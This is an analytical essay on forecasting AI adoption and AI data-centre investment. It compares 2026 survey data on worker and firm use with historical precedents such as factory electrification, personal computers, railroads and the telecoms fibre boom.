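The economic historian Paul David made American factories the standard example of slow adoption in a 1990 essay that compared the dynamo with the computer. By his figures, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in US factories in 1899, 17 years after Edison opened a central power station in New York. Their share took about two more decades to reach half. On a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, that is a speed of about 0.15, which means adoption takes about 30 years to go from 10% to 90%.

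*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories changed the way they powered their machines between 1880 and 1930. At the start, a steam engine or water wheel turned long shafts, and belts carried the power from the shafts to the machines. By the end, each machine had its own electric motor. The change reduced the energy needed to drive machinery, but Devine considers it more important that factories could produce more with the same capital and labour. Without shafts and belts, they no longer needed reinforced buildings of several storeys to keep heavy machines close to the source of power.

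The effect of electric power on productivity came later still. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, date it to the years after the First World War, when productivity growth in US manufacturing accelerated sharply. They attribute the acceleration to a new kind of factory designed around electric power. Productivity grew faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade in 13 of 14 major industry groups, which suggests a cause common to most of manufacturing. However, this evidence comes from one technology in one country, and the war changed other things too.

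Electrification provides two base rates, one for the share of power that came from electric motors and a slower one for the effect on output.

### When technologies arrive and how much people use them

Forecasters need data on more than one technology to estimate a distribution of outcomes. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2010) used data on 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They estimated that countries adopted technologies an average of 45 years after their invention, and that newer technologies spread faster than older ones.

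Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, examined 25 major technologies in 139 countries and distinguished when countries adopted a technology from how much they used it. When they plotted the number of telephone lines relative to the size of each economy over time, the curves for different countries had similar shapes, but some lay further to the right and some lower. A curve further to the right means that the technology arrived later, a delay they call the adoption lag. A lower curve means that the country uses the technology less, even long after it arrived, which they describe as a difference in the intensity of use.

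The average lag was 42 years. Non-Western countries used the technologies 47% as intensively as Western countries, after adjusting for differences in income. Over the two centuries, poor countries caught up with rich ones in how soon technologies arrived but fell further behind in how much they used them.

Fink and colleagues extended this work to 31 technologies, adding mobile networks and green energy. The lag averages 41 years overall, but it is 49 years for electricity, 39 for cars, 14 for personal computers and 6 for the internet. The technology alone accounts for 58% of the variation in lags, and the country alone for 28%. In forecasting when a technology will reach a country, the choice of earlier technology for comparison therefore matters more than the country.

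These lags are easy to misuse. They run from invention to arrival, not to widespread use, and they depend on the date chosen for the invention. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype of 1973, which gives a lag of 37 years, although electric cars were on the road in the 1890s. A lag for AI would be very different if the clock started with the first AI programs of the 1950s or with the release of ChatGPT in 2022. The sample consists of major technologies that both rich and poor countries adopted widely, so it can help estimate how long a successful technology takes to arrive, but not how often a promising one fails. Fink and colleagues found only 57% of the estimates for individual countries and technologies plausible and precise enough to use.

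Their most striking result needs the same caution. The lag shortened by about 1% with each later year of invention for technologies invented before 1990, and by nearly 6% for those invented afterwards. They also found that developing countries had caught up with or overtaken advanced ones in using the newer technologies. But those technologies are three generations of mobile network, and the figures measure how many people live within range of a signal, whether or not they own a phone. The result is therefore good evidence that networks now spread quickly, but much weaker evidence that people quickly make full use of them.

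For AI, the data on intensity of use are probably the more useful half of this record. A chatbot can be available in a country on the day it launches, so there may be hardly any lag left to forecast. How much people will use it is still uncertain, and the logistic curve is a poor guide to that. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies do not spread along logistic curves once intensity of use is included. The share of households with electricity cannot exceed 100%, but the amount each household uses can keep rising as prices fall and people buy more appliances.

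### How many people and firms used AI in 2026

The economists Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming run the most regular US survey of individual use of generative AI, with about 5,000 adults aged 18 to 64 each quarter. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026), a summary of their recent work, reports that 62% of adults used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024. The survey draws on an online panel, which could over-represent people who are comfortable with technology. But its estimate of the share using ChatGPT was close to that of a survey that recruited people by postal address and included some without internet access.

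The quarterly figures in Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* show that the share of workers using it for their jobs fell from 33.3% to 31.0% in late 2024 and then rose every quarter, to 45.2% in the second quarter of 2026. A year earlier it had been 35.1%. Logistic curves drawn through those two points with different ceilings give these forecasts for the second quarter of later years:

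| Ceiling | 2027 | 2028 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 52% | 56% | 59% |
| 80% | 55% | 63% | 73% |
| 100% | 56% | 66% | 82% |

The choice of ceiling hardly affects the forecast for 2027, but it changes the forecast for 2030 by 23 points. The latest quarterly rises have been getting smaller (3.4 points, then 2.7, then 1.8), but this is weak evidence of a low ceiling. With about 3,500 workers in each survey, sampling error alone can shift a quarterly change by more than two points in either direction. Adoption also dipped in late 2024, then rose above its earlier level.

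Evidence about particular jobs is a better guide to how high adoption can go. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, showed nearly 14,000 workers the ten most important tasks in their occupations, and asked which ones they did and which they used generative AI for. They describe adoption as widespread but shallow. In four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used it, but only one occupation in six had more than 70% using it. The share was 87% among computer and information research scientists and 5% among animal caretakers. No single task had more than 70% of workers using it, and nobody reported using it to drive a truck.

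What AI is technically able to help with is an unreliable guide to the ceiling on adoption. Several researchers have scored occupations on this basis, and their scores account for between 5% and 53% of the differences in actual use between occupations, depending on the set of scores. One set implied that 61% of medical secretaries would use generative AI, but 17% did. Among special education teachers, 71% used it, about twice the predicted share. Bick and colleagues suggest that privacy rules limit use in some occupations, while workers with more freedom over how they do their jobs find uses that nobody predicted.

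Bick and colleagues also found large differences in AI use between people doing very similar work. Workers with at least six months' experience of generative AI used it for more of their tasks, which they interpret as a sign that people learn on one task and then try others. If so, AI use could still grow substantially in an occupation where half the workers use it today. But enthusiasts may have started earlier, in which case their habits would be a poor guide to those of later users.

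Counts of firms give lower figures. The Census Bureau's survey found in early October that 24.6% of US businesses used AI. Most businesses are small, and the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that small ones use AI less. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper on the months around the turn of the year, reports that 18% of firms used AI, or 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

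In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents reported that their organisations regularly used AI in at least one business function. *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2026) attributes much of the gap between McKinsey's earlier results and the Census Bureau's to sampling. The Bureau draws a representative sample, while McKinsey's respondents are not a random sample and many work for large corporations. Question wording also affects the estimates. *Unlocking AI-Led Productivity Growth in the United Kingdom* (Bellon, Deb and colleagues, International Monetary Fund, 2026) reports that 36% of US businesses used AI in mid-2025, compared with 34% in Britain and 37% in the European Union. The Census Bureau's US figure at that time, under its old and narrower question, was about 9%.

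Forecasts for the next six months can also draw on firms' own expectations. A Federal Reserve (2026) note reports that about 9% of US firms planned at the start of 2025 to be using AI within six months, and that use by the end of June matched this. Firms had earlier been too optimistic. TechInformed describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis study in which firms' answers in the third quarter of 2023 implied that the share using AI would grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%. At the end of 2025, just over 20% of firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21% were using it in the second quarter of 2026.

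### How much people used it

All these figures count someone who asks a chatbot one question a month the same as someone who works with it all day. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, which uses the survey by Bick, Blandin and Deming, reports that in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used generative AI for work in the previous week, up from 28.2% in the third quarter of 2024. Over roughly the same period, the share of working hours in which people used it rose from 4.1% to 6.3%, and the share of working hours it saved, by workers' own estimates, rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

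Other surveys also find that occasional use is much more common than daily use. In a Gallup poll from February 2026, reported in Tech Newsday's *AI use hits 50% of U.S. workforce* (2026), half of employed adults used AI at work, 28% used it at least a few times a week and 13% used it daily. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports that among people who use AI at work, 24% had used it every day in the previous week and 30% had not used it at all.

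The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* notes that one series, by Hartley and colleagues, recently showed a fall in the use of generative AI for work, while Gallup found continued growth, as did Bick, Blandin and Deming. Growth is the better assumption, because the two surveys showing it are large and the Census Bureau's count of firms also points upwards.

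Adoption can also be measured by whether people hand over whole tasks to AI. Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI* bases its figure on a July 2026 survey of 1,106 employed US adults. That figure may prove a better guide to changes in how people work than the number who have ever opened a chatbot.

### Electricity, computers, the internet or apps

People who compare AI with electricity, the personal computer, the internet or consumer apps are usually comparing different measures as well as different technologies.

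| Measure of AI use | Figure in 2026 | Earlier record that measures something similar |
|---|---|---|
| Adults who use generative AI at all | 62% in the US | People who use the internet, a search engine or a social network |
| Workers who use it for their jobs | 45% in the US | Workers who use a personal computer |
| Share of working hours in which people use it | 6.3% in the US | Share of factory power that came from electric motors |
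| Firms reorganising around it | 44% of McKinsey's respondents say AI is scaling across the enterprise | Factories rebuilt around individual motors |

The last row is the weakest match, because a company can roll out a tool everywhere without changing how anyone works.

The first two rows support forecasting from a technology that spread quickly. Bick, Blandin and Deming (2024) compared the spread of generative AI with that of the personal computer and the internet, measuring each from the launch of its first mass-market product. They found that use of generative AI at work had spread as fast as the personal computer, and that overall use had spread faster than either earlier technology. This is the most careful comparison of its kind, and it partly supports both Narayanan and Kapoor and their critic oviahelens. The personal computer is a good precedent for use at work, but consumer technology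 is a better precedent for overall use.

When adoption is measured from a mass-market launch, AI's early lead partly reflects earlier spending on phones, computers and networks. In the early 1980s, somebody who wanted a personal computer had to buy an expensive machine, whereas most people who tried ChatGPT already owned a device that could run it. A forecast should include this advantage, but a faster start does not necessarily make every later stage of adoption faster.

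Electricity looks more relevant in the third row. At 6.3% of working hours, generative AI is roughly where electric motors were in American factories at the start of the twentieth century. If it followed their path from here, with a speed of 0.15, people would use it in about 11% of working hours by mid-2030 and in half after about 18 years. The survey's trend since 2024 implies a speed of about 0.26, which gives 16% by mid-2030 and half in about ten years. These figures are rough because they treat all working hours as the ceiling and apply a logistic curve to a measure of intensity. Even so, AI's share of working hours has grown faster than the electricity precedent implies, but far too slowly to reach most working hours within a few years.

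The same survey can therefore support a forecast that a large majority of workers will use AI by 2030 and a forecast that they will still do most of their work without it, and both could easily be true.

### Light bulb, dynamo or microscope

The best precedent also depends on which effect of adoption a forecaster wants to predict. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three kinds of invention by how they affect productivity.

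The light bulb made work easier and safer, and productivity grew faster while it spread. Once nearly everyone had one, productivity stayed at the higher level, but its growth returned to the earlier rate. The dynamo stands for general-purpose technologies, whose effects arrive in overlapping waves as they lead to further inventions, such as the redesigned factory. The microscope stands for inventions that make research itself more productive and so can raise growth for much longer.

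If generative AI is like the light bulb, the survey figures are enough for a rough forecast. In the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of workers had used it in the previous week, and the time saved came to 2.2% of all working hours. Users therefore saved about 5.6% of their hours on average, assuming they work as long as everyone else. If weekly use rose to 80% and the new users saved just as much, the time saved would rise to about 4.5% of all working hours. If that took ten years, the share of hours saved would grow by less than a quarter of a percentage point a year and then stop growing.

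On the dynamo view, that calculation leaves out most of the eventual effect, because people have not yet invented the products and ways of working that will matter most. The precedent is factory electrification, where the largest gains came decades after the first motors and spread across nearly all of manufacturing. A forecaster who holds this view would expect little effect on productivity at first and should not treat a lack of early gains as evidence that none will come. Because this makes the view hard to disprove in the early years, the forecaster should give a date by which the gains ought to be visible.

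The microscope analogy is the hardest of the three to quantify because it depends on how much AI speeds up research, which user counts hardly measure. One laboratory that used AI to find many new drugs could matter more than millions of people who used it to write emails.

Baily and colleagues find signs that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology (a "dynamo") and a tool that improves research itself (a "microscope"). They called the evidence "substantial" in 2025 and "suggestive" in the peer-reviewed version a year later. The 2025 version also cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings. Their table of earlier general-purpose technologies runs from the domestication of plants to the internet, which is too varied a group to provide a single speed of adoption. Classifying a technology as general-purpose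 is some guide to how large and lasting its effects might be, but little guide to how soon they will arrive.

### Fast software and slow organisations

The argument for grouping AI with technologies that spread quickly is that it is software, and the networks, devices and accounts it needs are already in place. An early study by Comin and Hobijn supports this, finding that whether a country had already adopted a technology's predecessor was among the most important influences on how quickly it adopted the technology. The others included its people's education and skills, its type of government and its openness to trade. Software companies can also add AI to products that people already use. Baily and colleagues cite GitHub Copilot for programmers and Microsoft 365 Copilot for office work, neither of which requires a firm to install new machinery.

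The usual reply is that organisations change slowly, even when software reaches them quickly. The spread of machine learning before chatbots is a closer precedent than the electric motor. Baily and colleagues recount that Amazon was using machine learning to forecast demand by 2009, but that it only began to gain ground outside the large internet companies in about 2018. Those companies had been digital from the start, so they had less to reorganise. Other firms could buy much the same computing power, but they also had to change their data, their procedures and their staff's habits.

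This can happen in hospitals even when a tool works. Radiologists who received AI diagnoses had difficulty judging how much to trust them, so radiologists working with AI sometimes got disappointing results. Another study that Baily and colleagues cite found that hospitals often could not justify adopting AI on financial grounds alone. Soto and colleagues argue more generally that speeding up one task may not help a firm much. If the delay is elsewhere in the process, work that is finished sooner just waits in a queue.

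Current US figures fit both arguments. In *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, Allen (2026) reports that about 41% of workers but only 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025. Much of the gap arises because large firms employ many people, but weighting firms by employment raises their figure only to 32%. Part of the rest may come from employees who use AI without their managers knowing, a possibility Baily and colleagues also raise. Individuals can start using a free chatbot in an afternoon, and some have evidently done so well before their employers decided anything about it.

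A forecaster can use fast precedents such as the internet for the number of people who use AI, and slower ones such as machine learning and factory electrification for the number of firms that reorganise around it. The share of working hours spent using AI falls between the two, and forecasts of it for the next year or two should rely mostly on its own trend. Using the slower precedents means assuming that AI will not do much of the reorganising itself. If it does, the nine-year gap between Amazon's forecasts and everyone else's will overstate how long firms take to reorganise.

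## Forecasting investment from earlier infrastructure booms

Adoption figures are little help in forecasting spending on data centres, because companies are building for far more AI use than surveys yet show. The usual precedents are earlier infrastructure booms, such as those in canals, railways, electricity, highways and fibre-optic cable. They can help forecast how large the AI boom will become, how long it will last, and how it will end for investors and for users. Each of these outcomes needs its own base rate, because the same boom can look successful by one measure and not by another. American railroad companies, for example, built for decades and left the country with a railway network, but many of their investors lost their money.

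### How large earlier booms were

In a widely reported comparison, the economist Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh of Columbia Business School set AI beside four American booms by average annual investment as a share of gross domestic product (GDP). The table uses the March 2026 draft of his paper, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026). The table's last column multiplies each average by the number of years.

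| Boom | Period | Average per year, % of GDP | Total, % of one year's GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railroads | 1865–1890 | 2.4 | 62 |
| Electrification | 1905–1925 | 1.1 | 23 |
| Interstate highways | 1956–1973 | 1.6 | 29 |
| Telecoms and fibre | 1996–2003 | 0.8 | 6 |
| AI (projected) | 2025–2032 | 2.8 | 22 |

AI comes first by annual rate. By total, the railroads were nearly three times as large, because companies kept building them for much longer.

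The AI row is based on building plans. Van Nieuwerburgh estimated that a 200-megawatt AI campus costs $8.2 billion and assumed that announced and planned projects could add at most 200 gigawatts, for a total of $8.2 trillion. Spread over eight years in an economy growing by 5% a year before adjusting for inflation, that is about 2.8% of GDP.

In the September version, written for a Brookings Institution conference, Van Nieuwerburgh raised the projection to $10.3 trillion, or 3.63% of GDP a year. The cost per gigawatt stayed at about $41 billion, and the capacity due to open by 2032 fell to 183 gigawatts, which would cost about $7.5 trillion. Most of the increase therefore comes from counting money that builders would spend by 2032 on projects that open later.

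The historical figures changed too. EconoTimes' *AI Infrastructure Scenario Would Top Past U.S. Investment Booms by GDP Share* gives the new averages as 2.24% for railroads, now measured from 1870 to 1890, and 1.10% for telecoms. The new period may explain the railroad revision. The telecoms figure rose by more than a third with no change of period, so it must depend heavily on the data or on what counts as telecoms investment. Van Nieuwerburgh told Brookings in October that the historical calculations use different bases, and that the railroad figure may be too low because it leaves out locomotives and rolling stock.

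That omission affects the comparison because the AI figure includes computing equipment, the equivalent of the trains. Such equipment makes up about two thirds of the cost of an AI campus. Without it, the September projection would fall from 3.63% to about 1.2% of GDP, roughly half the railroad figure. Excluding it all is an extreme test, since rolling stock was a smaller share of a railroad's cost than chips are of a data centre's, but it shows that AI's first place depends on which equipment the forecaster counts.

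A forecaster who quotes these figures should also say which version they come from. *By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) attributes a projection of $9 trillion and 3.22% to the Brookings paper, but Brookings' own podcast page, *The $10 trillion question*, gives $10.3 trillion and 3.63%.

In *Just how much are we spending on AI?*, the venture investor Tomasz Tunguz puts railroad investment at 6.0% of GDP in 1870, which he labels the peak, compared with 1.2% for telecoms in 2000 and 1.6% for AI in 2024. A peak year is higher than an average over two decades that include a depression. Averages also vary with the period chosen. A College of William & Mary working paper, quoted by the commenter tripletao on the forum Hacker News, puts railroad investment at 2.5% to 2.9% of GDP in each decade from the 1830s to the 1850s, but at 4.31% for 1848 to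 1854.

A forecaster can compare averages with averages or peaks with peaks, but mixing the two produces errors. An article from Columbia Business School describes the projected 2.8% for AI as larger than the railroad boom "at its peak", but 2.8% is an average and exceeds only the railroads' average.

The AI row also differs from the other four because it is a projection, while they record money that companies and governments actually spent. Van Nieuwerburgh's September scenario assumes that builders will never complete about 227 gigawatts, or 43%, of the projects in the pipeline. A comparable railway figure would be a projection made in 1872 from the lines planned at the time. A table that puts the AI figure in the same column as the others should label it a projection.

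### What companies had spent by 2026

AI investment ranks lower when measured by spending to date. In *Financing the AI boom*, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, compared how far investment rose during each boom. US spending on data centres and factories for computing equipment had reached about 1% of GDP by mid-2025. They considered the rise unremarkable by historical standards. It was about as large as the rise during the US shale boom and half as large as the rise in information technology (IT) investment in the 1990s. The property boom in Japan and the mining boom in Australia were more than five times as large as the AI boom.

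In reference class tennis, someone who thinks the AI boom is ordinary can therefore cite the BIS economists, and someone who thinks it is unprecedented can cite Van Nieuwerburgh. The two papers do not contradict each other, because the BIS figure is an increase that had already happened and Van Nieuwerburgh's is an average level that may be reached by 2032.

The gap has since narrowed. Five companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) dominate data centre construction. Van Nieuwerburgh reports that their combined capex rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to more than $400 billion in 2025, with more than $800 billion projected for 2026. Phillips Robins and Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, put the biggest US technology companies' 2026 spending on computing clusters at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. In January, Aldasoro and colleagues cited analysts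 who expected annual data centre spending to rise by between $100 billion and $225 billion over five years. The five companies' capex is projected to rise by about $400 billion in 2026 alone. That figure includes spending in other countries and on other assets, but the analysts' range was probably still far too low.

Epoch AI, a research group, publishes a series that avoids some of the problems with company accounts. It adds up data centre construction in the United States, networking equipment, and spending on computers above the 2015 to 2022 trend. Epoch AI checks the computer figure against imports of AI chips and Nvidia's sales to US customers, and all three have moved closely together since mid-2023. Because the series measures investment inside the United States, it suits a question about shares of US GDP better than worldwide capex does. But if firms buy fewer ordinary computers to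 afford AI, the series will miss some of the AI spending.

Van Nieuwerburgh's September projection will come true only if spending keeps rising steeply. If spending is about $0.4 trillion in 2025 and $0.8 trillion in 2026, it would have to average about $1.5 trillion a year over the remaining six years to reach the projected total of $10.3 trillion. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) cites a Goldman Sachs projection that annual AI capex will rise from $765 billion in 2026 to about $1.6 trillion in 2031. The two projections are fairly close, but both assume that nothing interrupts the boom.

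### How long booms last

Aldasoro and colleagues give start and end years for six earlier booms in four countries:

| Boom | Years | Length |
|---|---|---|
| US oil | 1974–1981 | 7 |
| Japanese commercial property | 1984–1991 | 7 |
| US technology | 1994–2000 | 6 |
| US oil | 2003–2014 | 11 |
| Canadian oil | 2004–2012 | 8 |
| Australian mining | 2005–2012 | 7 |

The six booms lasted a median of seven years, and leaving out any one of them does not change the median. Aldasoro and colleagues date the rise in AI investment from 2022. If the AI boom lasted as long as one of these six, it would end in 2028 in one case, 2029 in three, 2030 in one and 2033 in one. The base rate is therefore five in six for an end by 2030, and one in six for a boom that is still going in 2032, as the large projections require.

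Van Nieuwerburgh's table supports the opposite conclusion. The railroad, electrification and highway periods lasted 25, 20 and 17 years, and only the telecoms boom ended within ten. Using these four booms as the reference class gives a three-in-four chance that heavy AI investment will continue to 2032.

These classes give opposite answers because the BIS economists date single upswings, while Van Nieuwerburgh's periods are whole eras of building. The railroad era includes one of the worst crashes in American history. In 1873 the failure of Jay Cooke's bank set off a collapse that, as Tiarsmith recounts, bankrupted more than a hundred railroads and led to a five-year depression. Companies then built railways for many more years. A forecaster in 1872 who expected the boom to end within two years would have been right, and so would one who expected railway building to continue for 20. Forecasters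 who ask how long a boom will last therefore have to specify whether they mean the time until the first peak in annual spending or until the end of unusually high spending.

A constant hazard rate fits the timing of the first peak poorly. The six booms lasted 46 years in total, which gives a rate of 6 ÷ 46, or 13% a year. At that rate, 43% of booms should end within four years, but none of the six did. The risk of a peak seems to rise as a boom ages. Part of this pattern is a selection effect, because a surge in spending that collapses after two years may never appear on a list of booms. Based on the six booms, an AI boom already in its fifth year has almost no chance of peaking in 2027, compared with 13% under the constant rate. The 13% figure is safer to use for 2027, with a higher figure for each year after that.

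### Why rival companies build too much

Anyone who applies these precedents to AI has to explain why the same thing should happen again. *The AI investment race* (Rungcharoenkitkul, 2026), a BIS working paper, offers a mechanism. It models a contest in which a few firms will end up with most of the revenue. A firm that invests more improves its own chance of becoming one of them, but partly at its rivals' expense. Each firm ignores the loss to its rivals, so together they invest more than the technology is worth to society.

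A simple textbook contest shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose five firms compete for a market worth $1 trillion in profit, and each firm's chance of winning equals its share of their total spending. Each firm does best by spending $160 billion if the others do the same. Together they spend $800 billion, even though their spending doesn't increase the profit available. With two firms, the total would be $500 billion.

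In reality extra computing power is useful, so less of the money is wasted. Using company accounts and published deals, Rungcharoenkitkul estimates that AI investment is about 1.5 times the efficient level. The figure rises to around three times if demand responds less to price, because new capacity then attracts few new customers and mostly takes revenue from competitors. Returning to the efficient level would mean cutting investment by a third in the first case and two thirds in the second.

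The model also explains why such races end abruptly. Companies borrow to commit early and get ahead. If revenue then disappoints, indebted firms have to sell specialised equipment when the only likely buyers are in trouble too, which drives down its price and causes further losses. Companies in the industry also own stakes in one another, so a single failure can spread. In the model, only a strong improvement in productivity from AI can sustain the boom.

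PYMNTS's *BIS Warns That AI Debt Could Turn Boom to Bust* lists the historical episodes the paper relies on: the American canal mania of the 1830s, the English railway boom of the 1840s and the dotcom boom of the 1990s. All three ended in sharp corrections. The BIS's June 2026 annual report also refers to the canals and the British railways (Lichtenberg, 2026, *The central bank of central banks just released its flagship annual report*).

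A race for a dominant position plausibly drives AI investment as it drove railway investment, so the comparison rests on more than resemblance. But Rungcharoenkitkul fitted the model to present-day AI companies, and the three episodes illustrate it but don't test it. Testing it would require fitting it to past industries and checking whether it distinguishes the booms that collapsed from those that did not. The model also doesn't predict when a collapse would happen.

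### Railways, fibre, electrification or nothing at all

The mechanism does not settle which past boom is the best guide. The investment firm PIMCO says AI is most often compared to the nineteenth-century railroads and the telecoms fibre of the late 1990s, and considers the telecoms comparison useful but incomplete. Optimists often prefer electrification, which paid off over decades. Others say AI has no precedent. Forecasters can compare past booms on who pays, how much they borrow, how long the assets last and how fully customers use them at the boom's peak.

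The US government paid for most of the interstate highways, so there were no shareholders to lose confidence. That makes the highways a reasonable precedent for the size of a boom but a poor one for how it ends. Private investors built most of the railroads, with help from federal subsidies, and most of the fibre. AI's main backers are wealthier than the builders of either. Many telecoms builders were young companies with no other business, while Alphabet or Microsoft could write off a great deal of equipment and survive. The AI developers that rent computing capacity are less secure. In March 2026 neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had a public credit rating, and Van Nieuwerburgh describes them as in effect renting the creditworthiness of the larger companies.

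AI's use of debt is becoming more like that of the railways and telecoms. In 2026 the five companies' capital spending was due to exceed the cash from their operations for the first time. Morgan Stanley, which Van Nieuwerburgh cites, expects outside investors to supply more than half of the $2.9 trillion the largest cloud companies will need to expand from 2025 to 2028. Aldasoro and colleagues found that loans to AI companies from private credit funds, which lend without going through banks, had grown from almost nothing to over $200 billion. The funds charged these borrowers about the same interest as others, while share prices implied enormous future profits, so either the lenders were underestimating the risk or the shareholders were overestimating the profits.

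Some of the debt does not appear on the technology companies' balance sheets. Meta sold 80% of its Hyperion data centre project to the private credit firm Blue Owl, and their joint venture then borrowed $27 billion towards a cost of about $30 billion. Meta will rent the site under five consecutive four-year leases from 2029 and can leave at the end of any of them. If it leaves and the site then sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, Meta must pay the difference. A fall in demand for AI would therefore cost Meta money even though its accounts show little debt for the project.

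AI differs most from all three precedents in how long its assets last. Rails, power lines and buried fibre last for decades, so they were still usable if customers took years to arrive. Two thirds of the money in an AI campus goes on equipment that soon becomes obsolete. Bankrupt fibre companies left cables that later owners could use for many years. A bankrupt data centre operator would leave a building and a grid connection, but its chips would lose value quickly.

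The short life of computing equipment also affects how far spending would fall once expansion stops. On Van Nieuwerburgh's figures, 183 gigawatts of data centres would contain about $5.1 trillion of computing equipment. If it lasted five years, the owners would spend about $1 trillion a year replacing it at the same cost, even if they built nothing new. A finished railway needed far less replacement spending. So if customers keep paying, AI investment could stay high long after expansion stops. If customers stop paying, the owners can cut spending quickly by letting equipment wear out.

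Telecoms companies laid much more fibre than they could use, and most of it carried no traffic for years after the crash. Van Nieuwerburgh describes AI data centres as running almost continuously, with electricity supply limiting expansion in many places. In its use of capacity, AI looks more like electrification, in which utilities added power stations as customers connected. But heavy use doesn't always bring in revenue, because chips may be training models or serving people who pay nothing. A roundup by Conard cites an Allianz Research estimate that AI investment has outgrown AI sales by nearly 46%, compared with 32% in the telecoms bust of 2001. Revenue is a better measure than use for forecasting how the boom ends, because companies need it to repay lenders.

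Telecoms is the closest match of the three for predicting how investors will fare, and the match improves as borrowing grows. Electrification is a better guide to whether demand will eventually appear. Neither helps much in estimating what would be left after a crash.

The argument that earlier booms are no precedent for AI appears in the BIS's annual report. According to 金融界's *BIS警告：AI投资热潮或酿系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese news article on that report, the bank's economists think AI's economic effects could be very different from those of past innovations if AI systems become able to improve themselves and create new technologies. Such a change would greatly affect the returns on investment, but it gives little reason to expect that companies racing for those returns will spend the right amount. Pablo Hernández de Cos, the head of the BIS, warned in connection with the same report that competition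 might already have led to overinvestment. A forecaster who expects self-improving AI should therefore use a wider range for revenue and still take the record of overbuilding seriously.

### What happened to investors and users

Aldasoro and colleagues found that economic growth was on average more than one percentage point lower in the year after earlier booms ended than during the booms. The biggest drop followed the dotcom boom, which was small relative to GDP. This seems to conflict with the conclusion from Rungcharoenkitkul's model that larger booms end in deeper busts. But the model compares larger and smaller versions of the same race, while the actual booms also differed in who had lent the money and what else was going wrong. Six cases are too few to separate these influences, so a forecaster should not infer the depth of an AI downturn from the size of the boom alone.

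Who bears the losses probably matters as much. *Revolutionary road*, an article from *The Economist*, points out that the damage is limited when many individual investors each lose a little, as after the dotcom boom. In the British railway bust of the 1860s, the losses fell on banks, which then cut lending and deepened the downturn. The article ranks ten historical bubbles by what set them off, how much companies invested, how long the assets lasted and who funded the investment. By this measure, which it calls rough and ready, a potential AI bubble ranks behind only three nineteenth-century railway busts.

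Users often do better than investors. According to the economics website EconoFact, many waves of innovation went through busts even though the technologies became foundational. After the telecoms crash, internet companies could buy network capacity cheaply. The railroads benefited users less evenly. According to a Brookings commentary, farmers in towns with a single line had to pay whatever the railroad charged. A short shipment to Minneapolis or Chicago could cost twice as much per unit of weight as a longer one on a route with competing lines. Public anger led Congress to create a federal regulator in 1887, 14 years after the railroad crash.

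A forecast for users needs a separate question from a forecast for investors, such as what it will cost to run a given AI model two years after investment peaks. The answer depends on how much capacity survives and how many companies own it. A crash that left one or two owners could be worse for users than one that left ten, even if investors lost the same amount in both.

### Few cases, and mostly famous ones

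These reference classes are very small. The canals, the British railways and the dotcom boom are famous because they crashed, so they are not a random sample of infrastructure booms.

Van Nieuwerburgh's list is a little better in this respect because it selects booms by size. Of its four completed booms, the railroads and telecoms had dramatic crashes, while electrification and the highways did not. That is a crash rate of two in four, or two in three without the government-funded highways. Adding the canals and the British railways to those three raises the rate to four in five, but this figure is biased upwards because those two were chosen for how they ended.

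The lists also overlap, since the 1990s boom appears in all of them as technology, telecoms or dotcom. A better class would include every case since 1950 in which investment in one type of asset rose by at least 1% of GDP within five years, however the boom ended. The list by Aldasoro and colleagues, which includes oilfields, mines and offices, is closer to this than a list of manias. But a mine has little in common with a data centre, and mining companies do not compete for a winner-take-most market.

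The forecaster also has to define a crash before counting any. A usable definition for AI is a fall of at least 20% in the combined capex of the four largest spenders within two years of its highest calendar year. Nineteenth-century records are poorer, so the forecaster may have to count bankruptcies instead. A probability range of 40% to 80% for an eventual fall of that size is about as precise as the historical record allows. Narrowing this range requires evidence from AI itself, such as revenue and debt. Data on individual project delays and company growth offer larger samples, but for narrower questions.

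### The fall in AI shares in autumn 2026

AI-related shares fell steeply in the autumn of 2026. The Nasdaq Composite dropped 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, according to *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, November 2026). The PHLX index of chip makers' shares fell further, losing a quarter of its value over October and November, according to *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (24/7 Wall St., December 2026).

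A fall in share prices is an unreliable sign that an investment boom is ending. The Nasdaq fell by nearly 30% between July and October 1998, but companies kept increasing their IT investment for two more years. The Nasdaq began to fall again in March 2000, and this time the investment boom ended within the year.

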